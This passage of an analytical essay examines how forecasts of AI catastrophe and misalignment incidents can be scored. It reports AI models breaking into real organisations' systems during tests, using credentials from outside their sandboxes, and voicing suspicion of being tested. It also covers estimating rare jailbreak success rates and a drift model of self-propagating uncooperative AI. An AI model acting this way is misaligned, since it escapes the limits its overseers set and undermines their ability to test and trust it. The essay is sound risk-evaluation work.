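A more serious problem for AIRO is that models can copy their answers from market prices, which entrants see on market questions. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had beaten the market price, after correcting for the number of tests. Good Judgment adds that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has no comparably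 informative price, because few traders would expect to be paid if it happened.

The models may rely on published human opinion instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that language models give fairly consistent answers to a question on which people differ widely. The paper suggests that the models average what humans have written, with some influence from alignment training. If so, agreement among four models is closer to one independent estimate than to four. It is unknown whether AIRO's models do the same after searching the web. One test the paper proposes is to withhold published estimates from training and see whether the stated risks persist.

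ForecastBench would also barely penalize a forecaster who was bad at very small probabilities. If a forecaster answers 1% to 1,000 questions about events with a 0.01% chance, and none of the events happens, the total Brier loss is 0.1, about the same as for giving one non-event a 32% chance. A system could reach parity on thousands of ordinary questions and still be wrong by a factor of 100 on the ones AIRO asks. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters likewise thought AI was strong on data-rich questions and weak where data are sparse.

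Good forecasters have recently done badly on AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one within months. One such surprise proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Todd lists many errors, and most are underestimates. Forecasters who underestimate AI progress may well underestimate its risks too.

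### Substitutes for the missing outcome

When no catastrophe has occurred, evaluators can score forecasts of lesser incidents and extrapolate up a *severity ladder*. Suppose that in the running example all 95 onsets leak at least 100 records and 19 of them, or 20%, leak at least 1,000. If leaks become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the company should expect about 0.15 leaks of a million records in 50 weeks. But the 20% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 29%. Going from 100 records to a million takes four tenfold steps, so the calculation raises that percentage to the fourth power. This widens a roughly twofold range to a 25-fold one, from about 0.03 expected leaks to 0.7.

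Skill at forecasting small incidents may not carry over to catastrophes, because the two can have different causes. Many small leaks happen because agents are careless, but a takeover attempt would need some other cause. Smaller disasters could even make larger ones less likely. Some of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected warning events to trigger protective rules before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity. Forecasts of smaller incidents are still worth scoring, because there is no reason to trust a forecaster on catastrophes if they fail on smaller incidents.

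Forecasts of *intermediate indicators* can be scored sooner than forecasts of disasters. AIRO's models forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and their median for March 10, 2027 was 176. Anyone will be able to check that figure in the spring. The check will test whether the models can forecast capabilities, but not whether they can predict how capabilities lead to disaster.

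*Logical consistency* needs no outcome at all. An AI-caused catastrophe can't be likelier than a catastrophe from any cause, and a longer period can't carry less risk than a shorter one within it. The AIRO medians pass both tests. They also have an implication that somebody should watch. The 0.01% for the first year and the 0.47% by the end of 2030 together imply a risk of about 0.14% a year from late 2027 onwards. A coherent forecaster who expects that should also expect the 12-month forecast to rise about 14-fold by then, even if no catastrophe has happened. If it stays at 0.01% year after year without good news to explain it, the long-range forecast and the short-range one can't both have been sensible. (The test works properly only on each model's own forecasts, since the median may come from a different model at each horizon.)

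Consistency checks can expose a bad forecaster, but passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is good. A forecaster who divided every AIRO figure by 100 would pass the same checks.

A *conditional forecast* is an estimate of the risk if something else happens first. When each AIRO model assumed its own 75th-percentile outcome for the capabilities index, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. The institute's human experts gave a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. A single forecaster who held both views could give rapid progress at most a 50% chance, because any higher chance multiplied by 10% would exceed the overall risk of 5%.

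Conditional forecasts are harder to check against the world because they can't be scored if the condition fails. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to thought the models still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions. A condition can also be correlated with an outcome without causing it. For example, if AI advances fastest in worlds with lax regulation, the higher risk in those worlds may come partly from the lax regulation.

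To address this problem, the institute's researchers use the strategy game *Freeciv*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. The same set-up could test forecasts of small probabilities, because researchers can replay a game 30,000 times, which is impossible with a real year. As with ForecastBench, skill at forecasting disasters in *Freeciv* might not carry over to real ones.

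### Rare failures in small tests

Developers have one advantage over forecasters of catastrophe, which is that they can run a model as often as they can afford to. Suppose a company tests a new model on *n* tasks and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the company's 200 deployments each handle 1,000 tasks a week, the test result is compatible with anywhere from zero failures a week, which is the no-change forecast, to 600.

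Jones and colleagues get more information from the same test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. A prompt that a model refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance that a prompt produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and they estimate it by sampling many answers or by computing the model's probability of giving a particular answer. They then convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), take the ten highest scores in the test, and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line.

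Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.1%. On the line, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in rarity, here by a quarter. The threshold is then 0.56% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 2.1% for the top 1 in 100,000, which gives the developer an estimate for prompts that were not in the test.

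Jones and colleagues scored these forecasts against much larger sets of prompts that they had held back. Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Their baseline fitted a single bell-shaped (log-normal) curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the worst ten. The table converts their average errors into typical factors:

| Quantity forecast | Line through the worst ten | Log-normal baseline |
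|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | off by a factor of 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 | 300 |
| Share of set-ups that lead a model to choose a misaligned action | 11 | 13,000 |

The absolute error was below 0.02 despite the factor of 50, because many of the probabilities were tiny. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This difference matters because underestimates make a system seem safer than it is. The baseline is easy to beat in the second and fourth rows, where a modest error in the shape of the tail causes a huge error in the frequency.

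They also tested whether the forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 54% of the time. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test, and real ones can handle billions of queries. More importantly, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so the method forecasts only what happens when people do more of the same. It does not cover users who change their approach, or a model that ends up somewhere its developers did not intend.

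### The 2026 break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. OpenAI's models had also compromised another company's systems during a test that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own testing.

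According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), the three incidents disclosed in July spanned six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, someone who had reviewed 10,000 of them would have had a 65% chance of finding no incidents, and bringing the 3/*n* bound down to that rate would take about 70,000 clean runs. The rate also averages over different kinds of tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, so the risk may have been far higher than one in 23,500 in a wrongly connected test, and it would have been close to zero in a properly sealed one.

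A forecaster working from the public record in early 2026 had almost no history of such events, and a persistence forecast would have predicted none. The nearest thing to a warning was in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports published with each model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to two tendencies, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both.

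That deserves some credit, but evaluators can't score a described tendency as a forecast unless it comes with a probability and an end date. They would also have to count the other worrying tendencies in those documents that led to no known incident, because counting only the two that did would repeat the forecaster's dilemma. AIRO, which gives probabilities for misalignment incidents, opened six weeks after the July disclosure.

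Even the date of onset can be hard to establish. When the public heard of the incidents in July, a March forecast that a model would break into a real system by the end of the year would have appeared to precede them. By August it was clear that the first of the four incidents had happened no later than January, two months before the forecast.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic filter selected, and found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This offers only limited reassurance, because with four known cases, the 95% interval for the share of incidents that such a search would find extends down to about 40%.

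### Sandbox tests before and after

Anthropic also tests its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software safely, and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported an improvement in November. The figures appear in a Help Net Security article from the same month, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

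| Model | Scenarios with outside access | Forecast copied from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | none |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 3.3% |

The forecast "same as the last model" was wrong by a factor of 12 the first time and almost exactly right the second. The average error, 18 percentage points, describes neither case. Someone who followed only the Mythos line would have forecast 39% for Mythos 5.2 and been badly wrong there too, so "the last model" must be defined as carefully as "the last value" of an oil price.

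The success in the third row is also less informative than it looks, because Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish 3.3% from 3.1% reliably. Testing Fable 5.2 would not provide a separate check either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse.

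Anthropic announced at the end of August that it was changing its alignment and security practices, which was a reason to expect lower rates from later models, but hardly a reason to expect a fall to a twelfth of the old rate. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 may also make the model look better than it is. Help Net Security reports that it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

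### Forecasting a drift towards loss of control

A slow loss of control would offer even less to score than a sudden break-in. EleutherAI's model of this process tracks the share of AI development work done by uncooperative AI. It depends mainly on *leakage*, the rate at which developers accidentally produce uncooperative AI, and *self-propagation*, the rate at which uncooperative AI deliberately produces more of itself.

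A much simpler version shows why both are hard to pin down. Let leakage add 0.1 percentage points to the uncooperative share in each generation of models, and let self-propagation multiply the existing share by 1 + *s*:

| Self-propagation *s* | Share after 2 generations | Share after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.28% | 45% |

After ten generations, the three cases are a nuisance, a serious problem and a near-majority. A warning would be most useful after two generations, but evaluators would then have to audit hundreds of thousands of tasks to tell the cases apart, even if their tests caught every uncooperative act.

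The results of EleutherAI's model are very sensitive to assumptions about leakage and self-propagation. There is some evidence about leakage today but only weak theory about how it will change. Self-propagation is at present "almost none", and there are reasons to expect it to grow but no clear signal of how much. The model's author therefore puts little weight on the results as predictions. He would rather use such a model to monitor a situation already known to be good, so that developers could see a drift in time to correct it. He doesn't expect it to give a reliable reading once uncooperative AI is dominant.

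This more modest use produces forecasts that can be scored. Developers could keep rerunning improved tests on an old model, using the kinds of task it actually performed, and forecast how much more misbehaviour they will find with next year's tests. EleutherAI's author looked for this pattern in Anthropic's published results and found that the same model consistently showed a higher rate of misaligned behaviour on newer tests, with no sign of levelling off, so a forecast of no change would have been too low.
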